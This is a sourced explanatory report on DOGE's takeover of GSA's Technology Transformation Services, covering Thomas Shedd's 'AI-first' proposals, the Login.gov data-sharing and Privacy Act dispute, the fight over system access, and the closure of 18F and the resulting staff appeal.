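# DOGE at GSA's Technology Transformation Services and the "AI-first" agenda, 2025–2026

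## What Technology Transformation Services did and how DOGE took charge of it

Technology Transformation Services (TTS) is the technology arm of the US General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the rest of the federal government. In January 2025, people linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk, took charge of TTS. Its new director, Thomas Shedd, announced an "AI-first" strategy, closed 18F, a well-known technology consultancy inside TTS, and cut most of the staff. During the same months, GSA gave its employees its own chatbot, and officials there looked to AI for help reviewing contracts.

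### GSA and its technology arm

Most federal agencies depend on GSA for something. It manages more than 360 million rentable square feet of property and oversees over $110 billion in products and services under federal contracts. In early 2025 it had about 12,000 employees. Steven Schooner, a law professor who specializes in government contracting, told the Associated Press that GSA was "a choke point for all agencies" and could in effect stop all civilian agencies from buying anything (Tau, Goodman and colleagues, *Two of Elon Musk's top DOGE hires are a married couple*, 2025). The second claim is probably too strong. NPR had to correct an early version of *GSA staff facing massive cuts and fears of 'nonstop' surveillance* (2025) that credited GSA with almost all government contracts, because other agencies also do their own contracting.

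GSA's technology work is newer than the rest of its work. It grew out of 18F, which GSA founded in 2014 and named after its address at 1800 F Street. HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance site, had just had a disastrous launch, and officials wanted technologists inside government who could build systems or at least buy them competently. In 2016 GSA combined 18F with its Office of Citizen Services and Innovative Technologies and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a program that brings outside technologists into government. Together they formed the Technology Transformation Service, a third branch of the agency alongside the Public Buildings Service and the Federal Acquisition Service, which buys goods and services for other agencies.

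The Technology Transformation Service (TTS) operated on its own within GSA for about a year. In June 2017 GSA's acting administrator, Timothy Horne, announced that it would move into the Federal Acquisition Service. Nextgov's *GSA Reorganizes to Support White House Innovation Office* (2017) quotes Horne as saying that putting all the modernization offices in one organization would let GSA better support the White House. With the move, "Service" in TTS's name became "Services." The head of TTS has since also held the title of deputy commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service.

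Login.gov is the TTS program the public is most likely to have used. It gives people one account for signing in to many government websites, including those of the Social Security Administration and the federal jobs board, and verifies their identity. In 2023, the GSA inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found that GSA had misled its customer agencies by not telling them that Login.gov fell short of a federal identity standard. GSA began piloting facial recognition in 2024 to close the gap, according to the inspector general's *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

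Most of the other programs serve agencies directly. Cloud.gov hosts agencies' websites and applications. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, sets a common security review for commercial cloud services, so that each agency does not have to review them from scratch. The Centers of Excellence, which joined TTS in 2017, help agencies modernize their information technology. MeriTalk, a trade publication, also listed the US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, among the programs Shedd inherited.

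18F was the consultancy, and its designers, engineers and procurement specialists helped agencies build or buy what their projects needed. Its former employees reported that it had completed more than 450 projects for over forty agencies and had about ninety staff at the end. They gave these figures in their *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025), filed that May with the Merit Systems Protection Board, the federal body that hears civil servants' appeals against dismissal. The appeal presents one side's case, so it matters which of its details other sources support.

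Some of the consulting turned into permanent products. In *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (2025), David Eaves and Hillary Hartley describe how staff working for several agencies at once noticed a shared problem, published a reusable tool, and then built a shared product that TTS could take over and run for everyone. Cloud.gov and Login.gov began this way, as did Federalist, a tool for launching simple websites that already met the government's security and accessibility rules. They put the cost of getting even a one-page federal site through those rules at $3 million to $5 million. Hartley co-founded 18F, and the essay is favorable to it, though she and Eaves concede that some of the bets failed and that Login.gov had "uneven success."

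### Cost recovery

TTS has to earn money under an arrangement called cost recovery. It draws operating funds from the Acquisition Services Fund, a revolving fund that GSA spends from first and then refills with what other agencies pay for services. 18F started with what amounted to a long-term loan from the fund and had to repay it from its fees. In February 2025, according to the appeal, 18F charged agencies $250 an hour, or about $40,000 for one engineer working full time for four weeks.

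18F could not order anyone to use its services, so they had to be worth paying for, and the loan gave it time to try ideas that would take years to produce results. But Eaves and Hartley concede that the need for paying clients sometimes kept 18F away from the government's most pressing problems, and they recommend some core funding for any successor.

TTS as a whole did not break even. In October 2025, the GSA Office of Inspector General wrote that, after nearly nine years, TTS was again forecast to miss its cost-recovery requirement. The former 18F employees say their work "mostly paid for itself" and that they had unfilled engagements worth tens of millions of dollars when GSA laid them off. Both statements can be true because the forecast covers all of TTS, and 18F was one team within it. Still, "mostly" implies that 18F did not recover all its costs, and the unfilled engagements had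 not yet produced revenue.

### DOGE in law and in practice

President Trump created DOGE, which was not a government department despite its name, on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14158, published in the *Federal Register* as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). The order renamed an existing White House team, the United States Digital Service, as the United States DOGE Service. It also created a temporary organization within the service to pursue an 18-month agenda ending July 4, 2026. The official purpose was to modernize federal technology and software. DOGE therefore took over one of the government's two best-known digital teams on its first day. The other was 18F, which dated from the same period and had a similar mission.

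The order also required each agency head to set up a "DOGE Team" of at least four employees, chosen in consultation with the head of the DOGE Service. A team would typically include a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney. Agency heads also had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The order required the DOGE Service to follow "rigorous data protection standards."

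Much of DOGE's influence at GSA came through people who had worked for Musk. Musk visited the agency's headquarters on January 30. Nextgov/FCW's *Musk visits and asserts growing influence at GSA* (2025) reported that the internal staff directory listed a Steven Davis under the administrator's office. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm at the time that he was the Steven Davis who had cut costs for Musk at SpaceX and Twitter. By April, Tau and colleagues described Davis as DOGE's de facto leader. Davis's wife, Nicole Hollander, whose professional profile listed her as an employee of Musk's company X, was directing GSA's effort to sell government real estate.

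GSA's acting head told staff on March 20, "There's nobody working for DOGE here." But Heckman (2025), in *DOGE officials across government appear on GSA's shortlist of vetted personnel*, reported on a document in which DOGE officials dominated a short list of people allowed past security on the floor where the administrator has an office. The disagreement may partly be over what counts as working for DOGE. Executive Order 14158 put DOGE Teams inside the agencies, so a member could formally be a GSA employee while carrying out DOGE's agenda.

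Trump issued a separate order for the layoffs on February 11. The White House's *Executive Order 14210* (2025) directed agency heads to "promptly undertake preparations to initiate large-scale reductions in force." A reduction in force, or RIF, is the legal procedure by which an agency abolishes positions and lays off the people in them. Agencies were to start with offices whose work no statute required, diversity programs, and anything the administration had suspended or closed. They could hire no more than one person for every four who left, and could fill a career vacancy against the advice of their DOGE team lead only if the agency head overruled the lead. The order exempted public safety, immigration enforcement and law enforcement.

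The statutory test was the main danger to TTS because no law required GSA to run 18F. That put 18F among the first offices the order targeted for cuts, regardless of the quality of its work. Unions, nonprofits and local governments sued on April 28, arguing that Congress had never authorized cuts on this scale, according to a timeline by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. By then GSA had sent 18F its layoff notices.

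### New leadership and the staff interviews

The first new leader at GSA was Stephen Ehikian, a software entrepreneur who had sold two companies to Salesforce and then worked there as a vice president for AI products. Ehikian took the oath on January 20, and GSA announced the appointment as acting administrator two days later. GSA's *Stephen Ehikian appointed Acting Administrator and Deputy Administrator* (2025) states that Ehikian would speed up the adoption of technology and "work closely with the DOGE team."

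On January 24, GSA (2025) announced the appointments of Shedd and of Josh Gruenbaum, a specialist in corporate restructuring who became commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service. Gruenbaum, too, looked forward to "aligning closely with DOGE." Shedd, a mechanical engineer by training, had spent eight years at Musk's Tesla building the software that runs its vehicle and battery factories. TTS had been without a permanent director since November, when Ann Lewis left GSA and a deputy, Mukunda Penugonde, filled in. In his first public comments about the staff, Shedd praised them as "a unique team."

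Within a week, on January 29, Shedd required some staff to attend one-on-one meetings with people who were supposedly from DOGE, according to the 18F appeal. Most of the interviewers would not give their full names, and some invitations came from private email addresses. Other reporting supports this account. A Digital Corps fellow described 15-minute "touch-base" sessions in which the visitors gave only first names and had no government identity cards, and a calendar invitation in FedScoop's *DOGE 'touch-base' sessions with GSA staff preceded probationary terminations, source says* showed no government address for them. According to the appeal alone, staff also warned Shedd that they might be discussing federal projects with people outside the government, and objected to the lack of sign-language interpreters for colleagues who needed them.

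The interviewers asked each person for a recent "technical win" and how it had come about. In some cases Shedd reviewed an employee's code without warning. One GSA employee told *The Washington Post* that two very young men, introduced only as advisers, watched an entire video call without speaking (Zakrzewski and Siddiqui, 2025). Many TTS employees worked on other agencies' systems, some at the Internal Revenue Service or the Department of Homeland Security, and were reluctant to show that code to strangers. Shedd wrote to them that nobody expected them to break confidentiality agreements, and that they could describe a programming trick without revealing what data it had handled.

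A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that Shedd had initiated the interviews and that "getting a sense of the technical work" was an essential part of understanding the team. Shedd told staff that the advisers were still getting their credentials. In a recording of a February 3 staff meeting, he explained the missing surnames by saying that "we're afraid of those folks' names getting out and their personal lives being disrupted." This upset civil servants whose own names and salaries are public record, some of whom had just become targets of online abuse.

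The Digital Corps fellow believed that the interviews had influenced some of the dismissals that followed, in which 55 of the program's 70 members faced termination. The timing fits, but the fellow was inferring this and had not seen the decisions being made.

### The dispute over system access

According to the appeal, the next conflict came on February 10, when Shedd asked for full access to TTS's systems, including those that 18F administered. Full access here means administrator or "root" access, the highest level of control, which lets someone read and change everything in a system and decide who else gets in. A director does not normally need this. A screenshot described in *The Washington Post*'s *GSA engineering lead resigns over DOGE ally's request for access* (2025) confirms that the request covered more than twenty systems.

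The dispute over access peaked on February 18, when the engineering lead of Notify.gov resigned rather than give Shedd full control of the service. Agencies use Notify.gov to text people about benefits such as Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, so it holds phone numbers along with information that hints at their owners' finances. 404 Media's *Musk Ally Demands Admin Access to System* first reported the story, and Government Executive's *Longtime GSA employee quits rather than give Musk ally access to Notify.gov* (2025) includes more of the engineer's message to colleagues. The engineer wrote that Shedd would be able to download personal data "without anybody else receiving a notification" and could give others the same power. The team had offered read-only access, but Shedd had kept asking for full control without giving a justification.

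Every federal system runs under a formal security authorization, and agencies have an established process for amending it when someone new needs access. The engineer also wrote that the team had been "instructed to skip that process" and leave the system out of compliance for the time being. Noah Kunin, a former GSA official, told Government Executive that granting access without a written justification or an updated security plan would violate the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Kunin was not neutral, since he had recently begun co-hosting a podcast about oversight of Musk, but the 18F staff cited the same law in their own objections to Shedd.

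GSA's acting press secretary, Will Powell, replied that Shedd did not currently have access to Notify.gov and was working with agency officials to make sure that "all established GSA protocols and policies are followed" first. Powell said the purpose was to understand the systems well enough to find efficiencies quickly. That is a reason to look at a system, but it does not explain why read-only access would be insufficient. Executive Order 14158 does not settle the matter in Shedd's favor either, because the access it promised was for the DOGE Service, and only within the law.

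Powell's assurance and the engineer's message contradict each other about the procedure. The 18F appeal supports the engineer's account and also alleges that a GSA security officer ordered staff to comply with requests for elevated access from Shedd and any DOGE staff. Only the appeal mentions that order. The engineer's message is stronger evidence because it dates from the week of the events, and the engineer gave up a job of about ten years over them. But instructions to grant access don't show that anyone used it. A GSA employee told NPR around February 12 that existing safeguards kept new TTS staff, including DOGE's people, away from sensitive information, and that technical teams had seen no attempt to install software or write new code. About a week later, Powell said that Shedd did not yet have access to Notify.gov.

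## The AI-first plan of February 2025

At a staff meeting on Monday, February 3, 2025, Shedd explained what the new leadership wanted from TTS. WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff 'AI-First' Is the Future of Key Government Agency* reported the main ideas, citing unnamed sources, and *The New York Times* also covered parts of the meeting. On Tuesday, 404 Media's *Things Are Going to Get Intense* quoted at length from audio of the full meeting. *The Washington Post* also obtained a recording, and the Associated Press obtained a transcript. Shedd's words are therefore fairly well documented, although only excerpts are public.

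The phrase "AI-first strategy" comes from WIRED's sources, who said Shedd attributed the strategy to Ehikian, GSA's acting administrator. The strategy was closer to a list of ideas than a finished plan. In the recording, Shedd described one project as "something that we're looking for people to work on."

### Running TTS like a startup

According to WIRED, Shedd wanted GSA to operate like a "startup software company" and asked staff to think of TTS as a startup that had become financially unstable. In the *Post*'s recording, he used stronger language, saying that GSA and the wider government were in "extreme bankruptcy mode." He said he would have preferred to spend six months learning about each project, but the pressure for immediate change was too great. When employees objected to the word "bankruptcy," he answered that GSA was on track to lose $200 million that fiscal year, and that a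 private company's shareholders would be demanding $20 million in cuts that week.

Zakrzewski and Siddiqui could not establish where the $200 million figure came from, and questioned how an agency funded by appropriations could run at a loss. TTS could run at a loss because it has to cover its costs from fees, and it was failing to do so. But Shedd gave the figure for GSA as a whole, so a shortfall at TTS does not support it.

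This proposal needed little new technology. The Login.gov team was already releasing new code every two weeks, according to its *Program Roadmap* (2024). Shedd did not make clear which other startup practices he had in mind. A startup can drop customers who cost too much to serve, but Login.gov aims to serve everyone, including the one in ten adults without a valid driver's license or state ID. The clearest instructions were about speed and money. The goal was to "move fast and make changes," according to the transcript that Tau and colleagues obtained, and the same week senior staff learned of a target to halve GSA's budget.

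### Coding agents, automation and a contract database

An AI coding agent is a program that writes, tests and revises code from a description of a task, with limited supervision. According to both WIRED's sources and the recording, Shedd proposed making such agents available to all agencies. 404 Media also reported that the agents would write software for many agencies.

To do that, an agent needs access to an agency's existing code and a safe place to run tests. The agency also has to authorize the tool under federal security rules and assign people to review its work, because someone must be accountable if a benefits system makes wrong payments. The published excerpts do not cover whether GSA would build or buy the agents, which agencies would go first, or who would approve the code.

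Press accounts also disagree about what GSA would train the agents on. 404 Media reported that the material would include government contracts, while The Daily Beast's *Musk crony steamrolls over federal workers' legal concerns* described it as existing government code. The reference to contracts may be a misunderstanding, since contracts would be odd material for teaching a program to write software. In the passage quoted in AlterNet's *Leaked audio*, which drew on 404 Media's report, Shedd mentioned the agents and then moved on to contracts as another project.

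WIRED reported the proposal to automate internal work, citing sources who said Shedd thought much of the work at TTS and across government could be automated, particularly finance tasks. Automating a finance task means connecting software to the accounting system, writing down the rules employees follow, and deciding which unusual cases still go to a person. WIRED did not identify the tasks or give an acceptable error rate.

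The contract project was more concrete. Shedd wanted "a centralized place to put contracts so we can run analysis on those contracts," and said that GSA was trying to start on it immediately. Agencies would have to supply their contracts in a form that software could compare, and GSA would have to protect the confidential business terms in them. AlterNet pointed to a conflict of interest, since Musk's companies hold large federal contracts. SpaceX alone had received about $21 billion since 2002. The published excerpts do not show who would be able to see competitors' terms. Officials later looked to AI for help with contract review.

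WIRED's sources also described a much larger central repository for data from across the federal government. They did not know where it would be or whether it would comply with privacy law. Shedd may have meant this as a separate project, or the sources may have been combining the contract database with his plans for Login.gov.

An anonymous cybersecurity expert told WIRED that the plans raised "red flags," because newcomers to a field often think its procedures are stupid and only later learn how hard the work is. The expert was commenting on the general approach and had no technical design to assess. Shedd partly conceded the point, saying he would have liked six months to study the projects.

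Shedd told the staff they would be central to the plan. He called TTS the "gold standard" for solving technical problems inside agencies and predicted that demand for its work would "skyrocket," but warned that it would not escape staff cuts. One of 404 Media's sources called the reaction of 18F and TTS "pretty unanimously negative" and expected the administration to take the people it wanted and let the rest of the organization "wither away." That is one person's view of a large group, but the *Post* also found staff frustrated after a second meeting on Wednesday, where they learned little that was new.

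### The Login.gov proposal

The sharpest disagreement was over Login.gov. To verify someone's identity online, the service asked for photographs of a driver's license or state ID card, a Social Security number and a phone number, then sent these details to outside companies. *Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the checks GAO found in its 2024 and 2025 reviews. LexisNexis, a data broker, examined the ID for tampering, checked that the details belonged to a single person, and matched the phone number to its owner. A service run by an association of state motor vehicle agencies checked the license data.

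Those checks did not use federal records. "Login can't access government information on individuals," Shedd told the meeting, and it had no connection to Social Security. He wanted the agencies that held such information to provide secure APIs, which let one computer system query another. Login.gov would use them "to further identify individuals and detect and prevent fraud." Shedd argued that only an internal team could do this work.

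An API of this kind could do no more than confirm whether a name, birth date and Social Security number sent by Login.gov match the Social Security Administration's records. Or it could return the record itself, or let Login.gov search many people's records for suspicious patterns. These designs carry very different risks, and the published excerpts do not show Shedd choosing between them. They also do not cover how long Login.gov would keep the answers.

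The basic idea predated DOGE. Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2023) included plans to explore partnerships with agencies that could validate passports and Social Security numbers, mainly to help people whom commercial data did not cover well.

There was also a good case for it. GAO has estimated that fraud of all kinds costs the government $233 billion to $521 billion a year, though identity theft accounts for only part of that. Cruz Cain testified that by May 2025 GSA had found fraudulent accounts that had passed Login.gov's stricter level of verification, and expected fraud attempts to become much more sophisticated. The commercial checks also exclude some legitimate users. As Government Executive's *Login.gov to add passports as identity proofing option* (2025) pointed out, people with short financial histories may be missing from credit bureaus' data, and tests at the Department of Homeland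 Security found that comparing a selfie with an ID photo sometimes blocks real people and lets impostors through.

### The Privacy Act objection

During questions, an employee told Shedd that the Privacy Act forbids agencies to share personal information without consent. The headlines about an "illegal task" referred to this exchange. Shedd replied that users "would give consent to help with the login flow," according to audio quoted by AlterNet. He added that the idea still needed clarifying and might hit a roadblock, but that "we still should push forward." WIRED's sources had connected the "roadblock" remark to the central data repository, but in the audio, which is better evidence, Shedd was answering the question about Login.gov.

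The Privacy Act of 1974 protects "systems of records," groups of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifying number, such as Social Security's files on individuals. An agency may not disclose a record from such a system to anyone, including another agency, without the person's written request or prior written consent, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about a record's contents, so limiting a system to such answers would not by itself avoid the rule.

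Most of the exceptions cover matters unrelated to signing in to a website, such as the census, the National Archives, Congress and court orders. One lets an agency's own employees see records they need for their work, but GSA and Social Security are different agencies. Another covers written requests from law enforcement agencies for particular records, which would not fit routine checks on every user.

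The exception most likely to help Shedd is for "routine use," which lets an agency share a record for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the information. The agency must first describe the use in the *Federal Register* and give the public 30 days to comment. Social Security could argue that confirming a number to prevent benefit fraud is compatible with the reason it keeps the number. It would have a harder time justifying opening its records to a general search for fraud. Agencies that match computerized records to check eligibility for benefits also need a written agreement and must independently verify a match before they cut off someone's payments.

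The employee was therefore right about the general rule, but "illegal task" is too broad if it means no link could be lawful. Shedd's first answer, consent, was also the simplest legal solution. *Login.gov identity verification with biometric flow* (2024) shows that Login.gov already asked users for explicit consent before it passed their data to the agency whose service they wanted. A Social Security check would also need permission for a disclosure in the other direction, to Login.gov.

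"Push forward" is the weaker part of Shedd's answer. Designing an interface doesn't disclose anyone's records, so if he meant that staff should keep working on the idea, he was proposing nothing illegal. If he meant that GSA should connect the systems even without people's consent, the agency would have needed a legal exception first. The first reading fits his words better. But consent given at sign-in could not cover all of his stated purpose, because someone who agrees to an identity check has not agreed to a wider search of federal records. Staff also had reasons to distrust an open-ended assurance. Unnamed advisers were already reviewing their work, and a week later Shedd requested full system access.

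### What became of the plans

There is little public record of the coding agents. In mid-2025, 404 Media's *Github is leaking Trump's plans to accelerate AI across government* reported that Shedd had been pushing his team to create AI tools that other agencies would have to use. But GSA's year-end summary, *AI in Action* (2025), does not mention coding agents. It mainly covers USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies, and faster security approval for commercial AI services. GSA called the existing approval process "time-consuming and expensive" and expected to finish the first three AI approvals under the faster process in January 2026, almost a year after Shedd's meeting.

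The closest thing to a coding agent in GSA's published plans is the USAi chatbot, which GSA says employees can use to "generate first-draft code." Employees still have to test and deploy that code. GSA may have unpublicized internal tools, but a coding service for every agency would be hard to keep quiet. The year-end summary does not mention automated finance work either. It describes tests of chatbots that answer common questions and of AI that helps draft market research.

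In August 2025, GSA announced that people could verify their identity on Login.gov with a US passport. The user photographs the passport's data page, and Login.gov checks the details against State Department records through an API run by that department. GSA called the check the first of its kind and promoted it as a way to stop fraud and help people who lack other ID. TTS delivered it under Shedd, but the team had planned it before DOGE arrived, listing it in the 2024 roadmap for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

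The passport check answers most of the legal objection. The user chooses to submit the passport, and Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2025) describes the wider program as confirming information against agency records "with the user's consent." This is much narrower than a general link between databases. However, GSA's announcement did not explain whether the State Department relies on consent or on the routine-use exception, or what it keeps from each query. The roadmap reports more than 400,000 validation attempts in the initial launch phase, but not how many succeeded or how much fraud they stopped.

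Login.gov has since added other documents. It began accepting passport cards at the end of July 2026, according to *New ID type* (2026), a newsletter for partner agencies. It added driver's licenses stored on phones in September, according to *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026). Users of the phone version can preview the details they are about to share.

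There is no public sign of a working link between Login.gov and Social Security. The *Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026), published in August, does not list one among the features that Login.gov has launched, is working on or expects in 2027. A diagram of government records does include Social Security numbers, but its label covers "current and planned" sources. The link may therefore still be planned, but without a date.

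GSA still uses data brokers alongside federal records to verify identities. *LexisNexis Receives GSA Login.gov Call Order* (Quinn, 2026) reports that GSA gave LexisNexis another order for Login.gov identity verification in August 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, had urged GSA to use a single, carefully vetted company for fraud prevention, because each additional recipient of personal data increases the risk of a breach. Replacing a commercial check with a government one could reduce that risk.

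The administration has kept making Shedd's argument about the government's own records. On August 31, 2026, White House budget director Vought ordered agencies to adopt Login.gov on most websites where the public signs in (Vought, 2026, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*). He complained that agencies often pay companies to verify details that the government may already hold. Some of the administration's opponents now favor Login.gov too. In October, Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren cited Login.gov's passport check when they objected to the Treasury's use of ID.me, a private competitor (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire*).

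Wider use of Login.gov makes the question of consent harder. Users can avoid the State Department check by using a driver's license, but a Social Security check might apply to everyone, and anyone who refuses it could lose online access to a benefit. Verifying in person might not help, because Login.gov runs its data checks before sending people to a post office. *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (Robles, 2026) reports that agencies may still offer commercial identity services alongside Login.gov, though the order strongly encourages them to promote the government's service.

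## The closing of 18F and the staff cuts

Elon Musk announced the end of 18F four weeks before GSA sent the layoff notices. On January 31, 2025, The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published an article that called 18F "defiantly left-wing" and included the names and pictures of many of its LGBTQ+ employees. Early the next morning Musk reposted the article on X with the word "Deleted," according to the 18F appeal, and later that day X suspended 18F's account. On February 3 Musk wrote, "That group has been deleted." He was answering a user who called 18F "far left" and complained about Direct File, the free tax filing system that 18F had helped the Internal Revenue Service build, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

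18F still existed at that point, and its staff kept billing other agencies through February. On the day of Musk's second post, Shedd told TTS that demand for its work would grow. But in late February managers began moving 18F employees to other parts of GSA, sixteen in all. On February 28, GSA gave everyone left at 18F sixty days' notice of their layoffs and put them on leave immediately.

Shedd then emailed staff at 1:01 a.m. on Saturday, writing that GSA had identified 18F as "non-critical" and that the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in both the administration and GSA. FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch* reported that 18F's staff appeared to lose their email accounts right after the announcement and began phoning each other during the night. Musk posted "Deleted" again on March 2.

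Counts of the people laid off range from about 80 to about 90. *GSA eliminates 18F*, published by Nextgov/FCW, cites two laid-off employees for the higher figure, while *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*, published by Federal News Network, cites a GSA employee for about 85. The appeal covers five named employees and about 80 others, all with more than a year of service, so it leaves out any recent hires. It also puts the whole office at about 90. That figure probably excludes the 16 people managers had already moved, because subtracting them would leave 74, fewer than the appeal covers. The number of layoffs was therefore most likely 85 to 90.

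### The cuts across TTS

At a town hall the following Thursday, March 6, Shedd announced that TTS would become "at least 50% smaller." FedScoop's *GSA to reduce tech services arm by 50%, eliminate non-statutory work* reported from the prepared remarks that TTS would keep only work that law and policy required, that the administration considered critical, and that GSA's leaders had made a priority. It would also cancel the contracts supporting everything else.

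Shedd planned to keep programs including Login.gov, FedRAMP, Cloud.gov, the Centers of Excellence, and the Presidential Innovation Fellows and Digital Corps fellowships. TTS would also keep legally required websites and the Integrated Award Environment, a group of systems for awarding and tracking federal contracts and grants. Shedd warned that the teams behind these programs could still face cuts. GSA had already moved in February to dismiss most members of the Digital Corps.

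In October 2025 the GSA Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG) reported from personnel data that TTS's staff had shrunk by 67% since January 25. That figure includes people who resigned as well as those GSA laid off. By late May, more than 2,100 employees across GSA had accepted the administration's deferred resignation offer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Fired GSA 18F employees appeal to have jobs reinstated* (2025). Shedd told the inspector general's staff that TTS had probably made the most aggressive changes, partly because it was small and had political leadership.

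By then Shedd had narrowed the list of priority programs to five: Login.gov, FedRAMP, Cloud.gov, the Centers of Excellence and SAM.gov, the site where companies register to do business with the government. The fellowships were no longer on the list. GSA officials expected SAM.gov's budget to fall by about $40 million even though it was a priority program.

GSA planned more layoffs at TTS that fall. It dropped them after a federal judge ordered a pause on layoffs and the withdrawal of notices issued since October 1, according to Briefly's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order*.

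### The case for closing 18F

In his email, Shedd justified the closure by citing a GSA memo that required cuts to "non-essential consulting." GSA had been pressing other agencies to cancel consulting contracts, and defined non-essential ones as those producing only "a report, research, coaching or an artifact." Some of 18F's work fits that definition, because it wrote guides, ran workshops and advised agencies on buying software. But it also built things people used, including Direct File, which expanded from 12 states in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and a redesigned Justice Department website on disability rights law. Federal News Network concluded that 18F's work clearly went beyond GSA's definition, which seems right.

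The email also cited two executive orders. One was the layoff order of February 11, which applied to 18F because no statute required its work. The other closed the Federal Executive Institute, a training center for senior civil servants, and had no obvious connection to 18F.

At the town hall Shedd gave a financial reason instead. He said 18F had fallen about $18 million short of covering its costs in fiscal 2024 and had lost another $5 million in fiscal 2025, which was then about five months old. Its prices were already at the high end of the consulting market. A planned price increase would have brought it closer to breaking even, but would have made its staff "some of the most expensive technology consultants in the United States." This is a better argument than the one in the email. The losses appear to have been shrinking, though, since $5 million in five months comes to $12 million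 a year.

18F had been losing money from the start. In December 2015 the inspector general's office began a review after several senior GSA officials raised concerns about 18F's management. GSA OIG's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) put the cumulative loss at $31.66 million by June 2016. Managers had repeatedly overestimated revenue. They forecast $84 million for fiscal 2016, but 18F had earned $28 million after three quarters. It had also grown from 33 employees to 201. Its director of operations told colleagues that "there are some of us that don't give rip about the losses." Denise Turner Roth, then GSA's administrator, responded that GSA often funded new programs at a loss and expected to recover the money later, but she was disappointed by 18F's forecasts.

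The same evaluation found that between October 2014 and July 2016, 18F's staff spent 52% of their time on activities they could not bill to a client. That figure includes vacation, sick leave, training and staff meetings, which 18F's hourly rates were supposed to cover. Its financial model required staff to bill 50% to 53% of their hours, and they billed 48%. This gap explains only part of 18F's loss, because billing 53% would have raised revenue by about a tenth, while revenue in fiscal 2015 fell 30% short of costs.

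Some of that time was hard to defend, though. Staff spent 727 hours on 18F's own branding, including a new logo, and almost 14,000 hours on promoting its work, which the inspector general valued at $2.34 million. On 50 of the 202 agreements reviewed, staff started billable work before the agreement was final, so GSA risked not being paid. An employee had also customized a chat program to suggest alternatives when colleagues typed "guys," a very small item that later mattered politically. An "inclusion bot" was in the headline of the Daily Wire article that Musk reposted nine years later.

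A second evaluation, in February 2017, covered security. GSA OIG found that GSA had not approved 86% of the software 18F was using, and that none of 18F's 18 information systems had proper authorization for the whole period from June 2015 to July 2016. At least two of them held personal information. In 2025, 18F's staff defended the same kind of authorization rules against Shedd's request for system access. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because eight years had passed, GSA had accepted the recommendations of the 2016 evaluation, and 18F had begun submitting its promised corrective measures, including new controls on timekeeping and project review.

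No later audit on the inspector general's list of past TTS reviews was specifically about 18F. Federal News Network blamed 18F for misleading agencies about Login.gov's security, but the inspector general's 2023 finding was against GSA, and Login.gov had become its own TTS program. Government Executive (2023) reported that later that year the inspector general listed TTS as a whole as a separate management challenge for the first time, citing weak financial and management controls.

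The inspector general's audit of TTS hiring also covered more than 18F and came out in July 2025, too late to have influenced the closure. According to FedScoop's *GSA tech services arm violated hiring rules, misused recruitment incentives, watchdog says* (2025), TTS had misused a fast-track hiring authority, which sidestepped the preference for veterans, had picked some candidates for promotion in advance, and had offered recruitment bonuses it did not need. The commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service disputed the audit's methods and rejected its recommendations, so the new leadership was not simply using the inspector general's criticism to justify its cuts.

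The former staff's claim that 18F mostly paid for itself is consistent with Shedd's figure for 2024 only if 18F earned more than $18 million in fees that year. Otherwise, it would have recovered no more than half its costs. The appeal gives 18F's revenue only as "millions of dollars." The former staff also say that demand far exceeded what they could take on. But if 18F's rates did not cover its expenses, more clients could have meant larger losses. The demand shows that other agencies thought 18F was worth its price.

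### The appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board

On May 28, 2025, the former employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), asking for reinstatement with back pay. They argued that GSA had used a reduction in force as cover for punishing them and had broken the rules for carrying one out.

The appeal relies on *Losure v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1980), in which the MSPB held that an agency cannot use a reorganization with "no substance" as a pretext for getting rid of particular people. The agency must show it had a legitimate management reason. The former staff say GSA's real reasons were their perceived politics, their support for diversity programs, and their objections to giving Shedd and DOGE access to sensitive systems.

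Musk's posts are the best evidence for those appealing. He published them more than a week before the executive order that Shedd cited, and he attacked 18F as left-wing without mentioning its finances. Those appealing still have to connect the posts to GSA's decision, because Musk did not formally run the agency. Shedd's reference to direction from the top of the administration helps, but he did not name anyone.

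The whistleblowing claim is harder to reconcile with the dates. Shedd asked for full system access on February 10, so staff objections to that request cannot have prompted Musk's posts of February 1 and 3. The objections could still have influenced the final decision or who was transferred. According to the appeal, eleven of the sixteen people spared through transfers were also white men, but it does not give the makeup of 18F as a whole, so the figure cannot show whether managers favored white men.

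The alleged procedural defects depend less on anyone's motives. In a layoff, an agency defines a "competitive area," the part of the organization in which employees compete to keep their jobs. It then draws up retention registers, which rank employees by factors such as length of service, veteran status and performance. A higher-ranked employee may be able to take a lower-ranked colleague's job. The former staff say that GSA limited the competitive area to 18F, prepared no proper registers, and left them no way to compete for similar jobs elsewhere in TTS.

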